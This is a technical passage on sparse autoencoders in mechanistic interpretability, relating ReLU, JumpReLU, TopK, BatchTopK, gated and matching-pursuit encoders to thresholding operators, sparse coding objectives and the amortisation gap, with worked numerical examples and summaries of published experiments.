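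JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, describe. The L0 derivation treats each feature separately, so the implied penalty is a weighted L0 count:

Σ ½θᵢ², summed over the active features.

A feature with a threshold of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty when it is active, and one with a threshold of 0.5 adds 0.125. These amounts are comparable only if the atoms have equal length. Doubling a feature's encoder weights, bias and threshold while halving its atom leaves every reconstruction unchanged but quadruples what the feature adds to the penalty.

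### Two readings of plain ReLU

A standard ReLU encoder computes max(u, 0), which has no explicit λ. We can read this as a shifted ReLU with λ near zero, in which case the implied penalty only forbids negative codes and does not encourage sparsity. Alternatively, we can treat the encoder's bias as a threshold.

To see how, let p = w·(x − b) be a feature's projection, where w is its row of W. The pre-activation is then u = p − c, where c = −(b_enc + w·b) for that feature. Expanding the square gives

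½(z − u)² = ½(z − p)² + cz + terms that do not involve z.

Subtracting c from the input is therefore the same as adding cz to the penalty. As a function of p, plain ReLU is one-sided soft thresholding with threshold c, and its implied penalty is a weighted L1 norm, Σcᵢzᵢ. If c = 0.5, a projection of 2 gives a code of 1.5. If c is negative, the penalty term rewards activation, and the feature can be active even when its projection is slightly negative. In Gao and colleagues' ReLU baseline, the encoder subtracts the decoder's bias from x before multiplying by W, so c is −b_enc.

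Both readings describe the same function from x to z and differ only in whether they treat u or p as the operator's input. Zhu and colleagues use the literal reading to explain why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. On that reading, ReLU corresponds to a vanishing penalty, and the other two correspond to an L0 penalty or limit. But they also note in their proof that a bias can suppress small activations and that training can learn a bias for each feature. This weakens their explanation, because a ReLU SAE trained with an L1 loss can become sparse through its biases. The difference in shrinkage between L1 and L0 is a more convincing explanation.

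The identity holds for every activation, including JumpReLU. Relative to the projection p, a JumpReLU feature with c = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 has an L1 penalty of weight 0.4 plus an L0 penalty of weight 0.18. The feature becomes active when p exceeds 1, and its code is 1.1 when p is 1.5. So a JumpReLU encoder can still shrink its features if their biases are negative.

### The L0 price implied by TopK

On a single input, JumpReLU and TopK can give identical codes. Take u = (2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, −1.5), and then double it.

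| Activation | Output for u | Output for 2u |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | (2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0) | (4, 2.4, 1.4, 0.6, 0) |
| Shifted ReLU, λ = 1 | (1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1.4, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | (2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 2.4, 1.4, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 2.4, 0, 0, 0) |

All four discard the last entry, although it is the second largest in magnitude. Zhu and colleagues' signed operator, AbsTopK, would keep it. After the entries are doubled, JumpReLU keeps three because 1.4 is above its threshold, while TopK still keeps two.

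For the positive entries of u, the gains from keeping them, ½uᵢ², are 2, 0.72, 0.245 and 0.045. An L0 penalty of weight λ keeps the entries whose gain exceeds λ, so it gives the same code as TopK for any λ between 0.245 and 0.72. For 2u the gains are four times as large, so λ must be between 0.98 and 2.88 to match TopK. These ranges do not overlap, so no single λ reproduces TopK on both inputs.

In general, TopK acts on each input like JumpReLU with a threshold between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations. TopK keeps the number of active features at k by varying the penalty per active feature between inputs, whereas this penalty is fixed in JumpReLU and the number of active features varies. Makhzani and Frey mention an implementation of TopK that adjusts thresholds until exactly k units remain. If fewer than k entries are positive, the limit of k has no effect and the penalty can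 be zero.

How much the implied penalty varies in practice depends on preprocessing. Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder has no bias after W, so doubling x − b would double u exactly. However, they scale every input to unit length before encoding it, so the length of the original activation vector cannot change the implied penalty. The penalty can still vary with how strength is spread over the features.

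The match between limiting the number of active features to k and penalising each one by λ also depends on treating the features separately. When atoms overlap, some values of k match no value of λ. Suppose x has length 1 and lies midway between two unit-length atoms that are 120 degrees apart. Using either atom alone lowers half the squared error from 0.5 to 0.375, and using both lowers it to zero. One active feature beats none only if λ < 0.125, and beats two only if λ > 0.375. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the best code with k = 1 never solves the L0-penalised problem.

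### BatchTopK and gated SAEs

BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, keeps the nk largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, so the number kept can vary between inputs. The TopK proof still holds if we treat all the pre-activations in the batch as one long vector, and the same sparsity penalty then applies to every input.

For example, if u and 2u form one batch with k = 2, the batch is limited to four active features. The four largest values are 4, 2.4, 2 and 1.4, so 2u gets three active features and u gets one. Any λ between 0.72 and 0.98 gives the same result.

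During training, the code for one input depends on the others in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive value kept in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold θ. The SAE then uses JumpReLU with the same θ for all features, which implies an ordinary L0 penalty with λ = θ²/2. This threshold should be close to the one in training. With their batch size of 4,096, a dictionary of 12,288 features and k = 32, each batch keeps 131,072 of about 50 million pre-activations, so the cut-off should vary little between batches. The number of active features per input does vary, from one to more than 80 in one of their SAEs. The lowest counts came mostly from the token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information.

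Gated SAEs look different but reduce to JumpReLU as well. The encoder computes two values for each feature, one that decides whether the feature is active and one that sets its strength:

gate = w·(x − b) + b_gate

magnitude = ρw·(x − b) + b_mag

The code is max(magnitude, 0) if the gate is positive, and zero otherwise. The gate and the magnitude share the direction w and differ only in their biases and a positive scale factor ρ. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this arrangement weight tying and point out that it is equivalent to JumpReLU.

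To derive it, let u be the magnitude. The gate is positive when w·(x − b) > −b_gate. Multiplying by ρ and adding b_mag turns this condition into

u > b_mag − ρ·b_gate.

The right-hand side is the threshold θ. If θ is positive, the encoder is JumpReLU with that threshold, and the implied L0 penalty weight is θ²/2. If θ is zero or negative, the gate is open whenever u is positive, so the encoder is plain ReLU. For example, θ is 1.2 when ρ = 2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0.2.

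This equivalence requires weight tying. If the gate and the magnitude used different directions, two inputs could have the same magnitude while only one opened the gate. The code would then depend on more than u, so no one-variable thresholding operator could describe it.

### Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training

In 2024, before BatchTopK, Gao and colleagues tested whether a fixed threshold could replace TopK in a trained SAE. They left the weights unchanged, replaced the activation with either TopK at a different k or JumpReLU at various thresholds, and compared reconstruction errors at the same average number of active features.

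With orthonormal atoms, a common threshold could not do worse than TopK in this comparison, because it keeps the largest values across all inputs, whereas TopK may discard a large value on one input and keep a small one on another. For u and 2u above, keeping two features per input discards positive entries that contribute 1.45 to the half squared error. A common threshold that keeps four values in total reduces this contribution to 1.19.

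Gao and colleagues found no such advantage in SAEs trained with TopK. JumpReLU gave the same error as TopK when the average number of active features was below the training value of k, but a larger error above it. Increasing k reduced the error only until slightly past the training value, after which the error rose substantially. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k. This probably happens because training adjusts the encoder only through the k largest pre-activations and doesn't make the lower-ranked ones accurate measures of feature strength, so a common threshold can admit many of them on some inputs.

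Gao and colleagues removed the problem by adding a second reconstruction loss during training, computed with 4k active features and weighted by 1/8. The two curves then nearly coincided at all sparsity levels, though reconstruction at the original k became slightly worse. The curves also coincided for SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty. In some cases, training such an SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK or JumpReLU afterwards worked better than training it with a stronger penalty.

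### Encoders as projections

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same activations as projections. A projection onto a set returns the point of the set nearest to the input, so it is the proximal operator of a penalty that is zero on the set and infinite elsewhere. Plain ReLU projects onto the nonnegative codes, and TopK projects onto the nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries. For these two activations, the proximal and projection views are identical.

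The projection and proximal views differ for JumpReLU, which is not a projection. Its possible outputs are zero and the values above θ, and projecting onto that set (with θ included) would send every input between θ/2 and θ to θ. With θ = 1, an input of 0.7 would become 1, whereas JumpReLU returns 0. Adding an L0 penalty of θ²/2 for nonzero outputs moves the switching point from θ/2 to θ, so the proximal view needs only one minimisation. Hindupur and colleagues use no penalty, so they have to write JumpReLU as the sum of a shifted ReLU and θ times a step function, each of which is a projection of a shifted input.

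Hindupur and colleagues use the projection view to explain which data each encoder suits. They consider the region of activation space where a given feature is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, because the feature is active when w·x exceeds a constant. For TopK without biases, the feature is active when w·x is positive and among the k largest such products across features. Multiplying x by a positive constant doesn't change the signs or order of these products, so the region depends only on the direction of x and is a union of cones with their tips at the origin.

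| Activation | Region where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A half-space | Separable by a flat boundary, with any number of dimensions |
| TopK | A union of cones | Separable by direction, all with a similar number of dimensions |

They tested the role of flat boundaries on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle that contains the inner ones, so every half-plane that includes an inner cluster also includes an outer one. ReLU and JumpReLU features achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1 on an outer cluster, but at most about 0.5 on an inner cluster. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, although it should have been able to separate them by direction. The experiment therefore confirms the prediction that half-spaces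 do badly on inner clusters, but not the prediction that TopK does well.

The prediction about dimensions held up better. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK brought a cluster's error below 20 percent of its variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU, which are trained with a fixed penalty on active features instead of a fixed number of them, used more features for the higher-dimensional clusters and stayed below 20 percent for nearly all clusters and settings. In both experiments, however, each point belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas a language model's activation vector is thought to combine many concepts.

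The projection view also suggests new activations, since any suitable set defines one. Hindupur and colleagues choose the set of nonnegative codes whose entries sum to 1. Projection onto this set is called sparsemax and equals max(uᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen to make the sum 1. It is one-sided soft thresholding with a threshold that depends on the input. For the example vector u, τ is 1.1 and the output is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). For 2u, τ is 3 and only the first feature stays active, so doubling the input makes the code sparser. Their SAE, called SpaDE, applies sparsemax to −s‖x − wᵢ‖², where the wᵢ are learned points and s is a learned scale. Expanding the square gives 2s·wᵢ·x − s‖wᵢ‖² − s‖x‖². The last term is the same for every feature, and adding a constant to every entry does not change the output of sparsemax. SpaDE's encoder therefore also has the one-step form of a linear map, a bias and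 a proximal operator, but its weights and scale determine its biases.

### Classical operators with no standard SAE activation

ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and tied gated encoders all perform soft or hard thresholding, with a threshold that is either the same for every input or set by a limit on the number of active latents. None of them uses half thresholding, firm thresholding or the TL1 operator. The one-sided versions of these three operators return zero for u ≤ θ. Writing them in terms of θ instead of λ is convenient because SAEs usually learn a threshold.

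For half thresholding, substituting λ = (2θ/3)^(3/2) into the cosine formula gives, for u > θ,

f(u) = (2u/3)·(1 + cos(2π/3 − (2/3)φ)), with φ = arccos((θ/u)^(3/2)/√2).

The output jumps from 0 to 2θ/3 at the threshold.

The formula for firm thresholding is already in terms of θ. For γ > 1, its one-sided version is a weighted difference of two shifted ReLUs, which makes it easy to implement:

f(u) = [γ·max(u − θ, 0) − max(u − γθ, 0)]/(γ − 1).

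For TL1, let q = a²θ if θ ≤ a/2, where the operator is continuous, and q = a(θ + a/2)²/2 if θ > a/2, where it jumps. Then for u > θ,

f(u) = (2/3)(a + u)·cos(φ/3) − 2a/3 + u/3, with φ = arccos(1 − 27q/(2(a + u)³)).

With θ = 1, all three operators keep the first two entries of the example vector, as JumpReLU does, but give them different values. Half thresholding maps 2 and 1.2 to 1.80 and 0.92, firm thresholding with γ = 2 maps them to 2 and 0.4, and TL1 with a = 1 maps them to 1.86 and 0.88.

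## Checking whether the encoder solves the implied sparse coding problem

The JumpReLU activation function exactly minimises ½‖z − u‖² plus an L0 penalty, where u is the encoder's pre-activation. This doesn't imply that the encoder's code minimises the sparse coding objective ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z), and in a trained SAE it generally doesn't. The two minimisers agree only if the encoder computes the right u, which depends on the dictionary.

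### When one step is exact

One proximal gradient step from z = 0 solves the sparse coding problem exactly, even with an L0 penalty, if the atoms are orthonormal, the encoder weights are Dᵀ, the encoder bias is −Dᵀb and the step size is 1. Orthonormal atoms do not interfere with each other, so the activation's output minimises the full objective. A trained SAE can depart from these conditions in five ways.

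| Departure | What breaks | Can other encoder weights repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated atoms | Each pre-activation picks up part of the strength of every active feature that overlaps it | Partly |
| More atoms than dimensions | Some atoms must overlap, and many codes give the same reconstruction | No |
| Encoder weights other than Dᵀ | The step no longer follows the gradient of the error, so the objective may rise | Trained weights can do better or worse than Dᵀ |
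| Atoms of length ℓ ≠ 1 | With weights Dᵀ, each pre-activation is ℓ² times too large | Yes, with the threshold adjusted too |
| Step size η ≠ 1 | With orthonormal atoms, active strengths are η times their correct value and the selection changes | Yes, by rescaling back to η = 1 |

For example, if an atom has length ℓ = 2, is orthogonal to the others and x equals that atom, the correct strength is 1 but the encoder returns 4. Dividing the encoder row by ℓ² and setting the hard threshold to √(2λ)/ℓ fixes this, but overlap between atoms is harder to fix.

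*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) bounds the squared error of an SAE whose encoder and decoder both use the true feature directions. For inputs with a single active feature, the error is at most M²μ² times the signal's power, where M is the number of features and μ is the largest inner product between two of them. The bound is zero for orthogonal features. With 16,384 features, however, it exceeds the signal's power once μ passes 0.00006, so it is uninformative for the overcomplete dictionaries that SAEs use.

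### Two overlapping atoms

Take two unit-length atoms with inner product 0.6, no decoder bias, and an input x equal to the first atom. Let θ = 0.5, so each active feature adds λ = 0.125 to the objective. The correct code is (1, 0).

An encoder with weights Dᵀ computes u = (1, 0.6). Both values exceed the threshold, so the code is (1, 0.6), and the second feature is a false activation. A second step subtracts the gradient Dᵀ(Dz − x) = (0.36, 0.6), which leaves (0.64, 0). This removes the false feature but makes the first feature too weak, because the gradient was computed while the overlapping false feature was still active. The third step gives (1, 0.216) before thresholding and (1, 0) after it, and further steps leave the code unchanged.

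| Step | Code | Half squared error | L0 penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 (the encoder) | (1, 0.6) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 2 | (0.64, 0) | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.190 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The encoder's code has more than three times the objective value of the final code. If the inner product were 0.9, the encoder would return (1, 0.9), with an objective of 0.655, which is worse than returning no features. One step of soft thresholding can also miss the minimiser. With λ = 0.5 and an inner product of 0.6, it gives (0.5, 0.1), while the L1 minimiser is (0.5, 0).

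The later steps add what statisticians call explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. A wet roof is evidence of rain, which would account for the wet lawn and so make it less likely that the sprinkler was on. Similarly, once the first atom accounts for x, the second atom's projection of 0.6 is no longer evidence that the second feature is active.

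### What other encoder weights can repair

The encoder can also get this input right in one step if its weights differ from the atoms. Let the second row of W be w₂ = (d₂ − 0.6d₁)/0.64, and define w₁ the same way with the atoms swapped. Then w₂·d₁ = 0 and w₂·d₂ = 1, so the pre-activations for x = d₁ are (1, 0), and u equals the true strengths for every noiseless combination of the two atoms. However, w₂ has length 1.25, so noise in x has a larger effect on u.

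Even with these weights, the encoder does not always minimise the objective. Suppose x = d₁ + 0.55d₂. The encoder keeps both features, and the objective is 0.25. Dropping the second feature and raising the first to 1.33 lowers it to 0.222. When the first feature is active, including the second lowers the objective only if its strength exceeds 0.625, because the first can reconstruct part of its contribution. When the second feature is present alone, the threshold is 0.5, so no fixed threshold on u₂ is correct in both cases.

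Vafaii and colleagues prove a probabilistic version of this. In their model, features are either on or off and x contains Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to another atom, no function of a single projection w·x equals, for every x, the probability that the feature is on given x. Their result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and gated encoders with tied weights. It does not cover TopK, where whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' projections.

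An encoder cannot cancel all overlaps when the dictionary is overcomplete (M > n). Cancelling them requires wᵢ·dⱼ = 0 for every pair of different features and wᵢ·dᵢ = 1, which makes WD the M × M identity matrix. The identity has rank M, but WD has rank at most n because W is M × n and D is n × M.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) show in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the activation function cannot remove the effect of the remaining overlaps by setting small or negative values to zero. ReLU removes a negative wᵢ·dⱼ when feature j is active alone, but when i and j are active together, the negative overlap reduces the output for i. Recovering every code with up to two active features therefore requires every overlap to be zero, which the rank of WD makes impossible. Their proof is for ReLU, but JumpReLU and TopK also pass active values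 through unchanged, so the argument applies to them too.

The unavoidable overlaps can be small. If wᵢ·dᵢ = 1 for every feature, the root-mean-square of the other overlaps is at least √((M − n)/(n(M − 1))), which is about 0.02 for 2,304 dimensions and 16 atoms per dimension. With 50 active features of strength 1 and overlaps of random sign, the typical error in a pre-activation is then about 0.14, enough to move weak features across a threshold but not strong ones. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, and it is compatible with earlier results in which a one-pass encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes.

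### Measuring the amortisation gap

Training an encoder once and reusing it on every input is a form of amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the optimal ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a zero gap requires an encoder that is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation vector.

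O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each true feature and its learned match. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the standard one. Optimising each code separately, starting from the SAE's code, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding beat the others by over 10 percent, but optimising codes on the SAE's dictionary gave no clear advantage over its encoder. The true feature strengths came from a normal distribution, so many were negative. A ReLU code cannot represent negative strengths, which may explain some of sparse coding's lead.

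In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was responsible for poor recovery. They trained SAEs on synthetic data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested on those combinations. They froze each SAE's dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding, started either from zero or from the encoder's code. Neither start improved recovery meaningfully, because the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions, which no solver can correct. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes gave about 97 percent accuracy on a classification task at every size from 50 to 10,000 features.

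Learning the dictionary with FISTA does not fully solve the problem either. It reached an MCC of about 0.98 with 100 features and 1,000 training samples, but only about 0.3 with 10,000 features. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, classifiers trained on the FISTA codes averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. The two methods differ in both dictionary and inference, so the gain over the SAE may not come from better inference.

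O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 atoms.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active features | Median explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The explanation score measures how well GPT-4o could predict where a feature is active from a written description of it. The hidden layer improved all three measures over the one-pass encoder, but 22 percent of its features never activated, compared with 11 percent for the one-pass encoder. The iterative solver's higher error is hard to interpret because its codes were much sparser, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly.

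The largest reported gains for iterative inference come from Vafaii and colleagues. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder and infers on-or-off features in ten steps, during which overlapping features suppress each other. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 features, a classifier limited to one feature reached 78.9 percent accuracy with BeFOND and 77.4 percent with the best one-pass SAE they trained on the same 50 million tokens. On RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention changes one attribute without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best one-pass SAE scored 0.748.

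BeFOND also learns its dictionary differently, and iteration alone does not explain its gains, since an iterative baseline with an ordinary optimiser did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests (75.1 percent and 0.685). The synthetic data provide better evidence for explaining away, because switching off the interactions between features hurt dictionary recovery more as the overlaps grew.

### Matching-pursuit encoders

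Zhu and colleagues suggest extending their one-step encoder to several steps but leave this to future work. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built a multi-step encoder from a different classical algorithm, matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE starts with the residual r = x − b and repeats three operations:

1. Find the atom with the largest inner product with r.
2. Add that inner product to the atom's strength in the code.
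3. Subtract the atom's contribution from r.

In the two-atom example, the encoder picks d₁ with strength 1, the residual becomes zero, and the code is correct after one step. But matching pursuit is greedy and can overshoot. For x = d₁ + d₂, both inner products are 1.6. If the encoder picks d₁ first, it assigns 1.6 to d₁ and then 0.64 to d₂. This version never reduces the first strength. Half the squared error is 0.115, much lower than the 0.576 for the one-step code (1.6, 1.6), but iterative thresholding converges to the exact answer, (1, 1).

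On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-pass SAEs. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level. With ten active features, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it used for any single image overlapped less. They conclude that one-pass encoders favour nearly orthogonal dictionaries because those are the ones such encoders can decode. The group's companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested synthetic hierarchies in which parent and child features are orthogonal but siblings overlap, and found that only MP-SAE preserved both patterns.

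Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, tested several SAEs at increasing levels of overlap between features. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for every type except MP-SAE. MP-SAE's explained variance rose, but its features matched the true ones less well. The paper's explanation is that the more flexible encoder uses the overlap to reduce reconstruction error without learning the underlying features.

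### Alternating proximal training

Classical dictionary learning alternates between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to SAEs. With the encoder fixed, its method finds the best decoder directly by solving a linear least-squares problem. It then fixes the decoder and updates the encoder by gradient descent. The method is called "proximal" because of a quadratic penalty on how far the weights move in each round, not because of the sparsity penalty.

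Under certain assumptions, they prove that such alternation never raises the training loss, and that it converges to a critical point if the weights stay bounded. The proof assumes that the encoder problem is solved exactly. Gradient descent does not do this, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they run. In their experiments on MNIST and Gemma-2-2B, the method did better than ordinary training when data were scarce. The trained SAE still computes its code in one pass, so the limits on one-pass encoders still apply.

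### Is a cheap encoder good enough?

The practical reason to use a one-pass encoder is that it needs less computation. Each step of matching pursuit or iterative thresholding compares the residual with every atom, which takes about as much computation as the whole one-pass encoder, so 50 steps of matching pursuit take roughly 50 times as much. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) treats it as an open question which sparse coding algorithms can scale to tens of millions of features.

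O'Neill and colleagues attribute the preference for simple encoders to a concern that stronger ones might extract features the language model does not itself use. They consider this too restrictive, since a transformer layer's activations result from many rounds of nonlinear computation. However, the *SynthSAEBench* result partly supports the concern, and the frozen-dictionary experiments suggest that better inference helps little until the dictionary improves.

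However, the dictionary depends on the encoder because training adjusts it using the encoder's codes. If the encoder cannot separate two overlapping features, the dictionary may never contain them. Freezing a finished dictionary and swapping the solver cannot detect this loss. A one-pass encoder is reasonable when the features of interest are strong and overlap little, but it is riskier for hierarchies, closely related concepts and weak features, where the overlap can be as large as the signal.

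### A check for a trained SAE

Anyone with a trained SAE can test how far its codes are from solving the implied problem:

1. Fix D and b. Rescale each atom to unit length, and multiply its feature's code and threshold by the atom's old length.
2. Set the penalty. For JumpReLU, use ½θᵢ² per active feature. For TopK, use the limit k. For a ReLU SAE, use the L1 weight from training, converted to the ½ convention.
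3. Find L, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The smaller matrix DDᵀ has the same one. Set the step size η to 1/L or slightly less.
4. Starting from the encoder's code, repeat z ← prox_ηλR(z − ηDᵀ(Dz + b − x)) until the code settles, keeping it nonnegative.
5. Record the objective before and after, and count the features that switched on or off.

The threshold in step 4 must shrink with the step size, to θᵢ√η for JumpReLU and ηλ for L1. In the two-atom example, L is 1.6, so η is 0.625 and the hard threshold is 0.395. The first step switches off the second feature, taking the code from (1, 0.6) to (0.775, 0). The code then moves to (0.916, 0) and approaches (1, 0), and the objective falls from 0.43 to 0.125. If the objective rises at any step, the implementation has a bug.

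With an L1 penalty the problem is convex, so the procedure reaches the global minimum and the change in objective measures the encoder's whole shortfall. With L0 or TopK, the procedure can stop at a local minimum, and a small step size η makes this likely. With 16 atoms per dimension, η is at most 1/16, so an inactive JumpReLU feature switches on only if its inner product with the residual exceeds 4θ, and an active one switches off only if its updated strength falls to θ/4 or below. An unchanged set of active features is therefore weak evidence that the encoder activated a good set.

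A stricter test for JumpReLU is to update one feature at a time. With the other features held fixed, the best value of zᵢ is found by applying the hard threshold, with the full θᵢ, to zᵢ + dᵢ·(x − b − Dz). This update cannot raise the objective, and in the two-atom example it removes the false activation in the first sweep, whichever feature is updated first.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent, with a step size of 1/L. They used an L1 penalty for every SAE, including JumpReLU and TopK, so they tested whether a solver recovers the true features better rather than whether each code minimises its own implied objective.

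The check above is most informative on the kind of text the SAE will be used on. Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal L1 dictionary and its codes must satisfy, including that no feature is active only when another one is. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but violated them more as the test data became less similar to it.

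## Matching the training loss to the activation and learning the threshold

A sparsity penalty can enter an SAE through the activation function, whose implied penalty determines the code for a given pre-activation. It can also enter through the training loss, where it influences the learned weights, biases and thresholds. Zhu and colleagues derive a training objective in which the same term λR appears in both places, although they allow its coefficient to differ between the two. In practice, the two penalties are often different functions as well.

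| Activation | Usual penalty in the loss | Direct effect of the loss penalty on an active feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 | Lowers its strength by λ |
| ReLU | Square root, Lp or tanh | Lowers weak strengths more than strong ones |
| TopK, BatchTopK | None | None |
| JumpReLU | L0 | None |
| Gated, tied weights | L1 on the gate | None on the magnitude, though the two share a direction |

### Which pairs shrink the code

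When L1 is used in both the training loss and the activation, the code for an isolated feature falls short by λ, not 2λ. For a feature of strength 3, with λ = 1 and a ReLU shifted by 1, the code is 2. This value minimises ½(z − 3)² + z, so the loss has zero gradient there. If the shift were 0.4, training would lower the encoder's bias by 0.6 and the code would again be 2. The code depends only on the combined offset from the shift and the bias, so the L1 weight in the loss determines the shrinkage.

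The code shrinks twice if someone trains a ReLU SAE with L1 and then adds a shifted ReLU to remove weak features. If each step subtracts 1, a feature strength of 3 falls to 2 in training and to 1 after the shift. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 would also remove weak features but leave the 2 unchanged.

ReLU codes can also shrink for a reason unrelated to the penalty. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* calls this regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input lowers the learned coefficient. In an SAE, the noise comes from interference between features, and the effect should be largest for rare features. Retraining the decoder cannot fix it because the error is in the encoder.

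TopK needs no penalty in the loss because its implied penalty is zero for every code it can output. As Bal notes, only the reconstruction loss affects the k surviving strengths. Adding an L1 penalty would bring back shrinkage, and it would not make the code sparser as long as at least k pre-activations stayed positive.

L0 suits JumpReLU for a similar reason. The L0 count is the same at every strength above θ, so it does not shrink active features. Any other penalty that is constant at and above θ, such as an MCP that levels off by θ, gives the same loss as an L0 penalty of equal height, because JumpReLU never outputs a value between 0 and θ. But equal losses need not produce equal gradients. Automatic differentiation multiplies the penalty's slope by the derivative of the code z, and that slope is zero where the penalty is flat. Unless the software assigns a nonzero slope at z = 0, the threshold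 gets a gradient from the reconstruction error but none from the penalty, and it drifts towards zero. Implementations therefore need a separate rule for differentiating the L0 count.

Gated SAEs avoid such a rule by adding two terms to the loss. One is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's values, and the other is the error in reconstructing x from those values through a frozen copy of the decoder. Both terms have useful derivatives, although the gate's on-off decision does not. L1 shrinks the gate's values, but a separate scale and bias set the strengths in the final code.

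### Non-convex penalties in the loss alone

Several groups have kept ReLU and replaced only the L1 term in the loss. For an isolated feature, the shrinkage at the best code is λ times the penalty's slope there, so the slope determines how much each replacement shrinks weak and strong features.

| Penalty for z ≥ 0 | Slope at z = 0.1 | Slope at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L1: z | 1 | 1 |
| Square root: √z | 1.58 | 0.29 |
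| Lp with p = 0.2: z^0.2 | 1.26 | 0.08 |
| Log-sum with ε = 1: log(1 + z/ε) | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Tanh with A = B = 1: (A/B)·tanh(Bz) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The square-root penalty keeps p fixed at 1/2. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, instead lower p during training, a method they call p-annealing. At training step s the penalty is

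λ_s·Σ zᵢ^(p_s).

They hold p at 1 (the L1 penalty) for a while, then lower it linearly to 0.2. They do this because early experiments suggested that training with a low p from the start is more likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum.

Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so at each step they multiply λ by the ratio of Σ zᵢ^p under the old p to its value under the new p, computed over recent batches. If two features had strengths of 0.1 and 3 throughout, λ would grow by a factor of 1.65 by the end. The weighted slope would rise from 1 to 2.08 for the weak feature and fall from 1 to 0.14 for the strong one. The total penalty would stay the same, but most of the pressure to shrink would move to the weak feature.

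Karvonen and colleagues write the reconstruction term of their baseline as ‖x − x̂‖, without the square, which matters when comparing coefficients. A coefficient c in their loss corresponds to λ = c·‖x − x̂‖ in the ½ convention, so the effective weight falls as reconstruction improves.

The tanh penalty comes from a February note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It is a smooth relative of MCP. Its slope is A near zero, as with an L1 penalty of weight A, and almost vanishes once Bz is large. It gave a better trade-off between the number of active features and the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But the features were much harder to interpret, and more of them were active very often, some on over 10 percent of inputs. One theory was that L1 keeps features rare by penalising strong activations. If the simplest version of that theory were right, a large enough tanh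 penalty would also have removed the frequent features, but it did not, and the team set the method aside.

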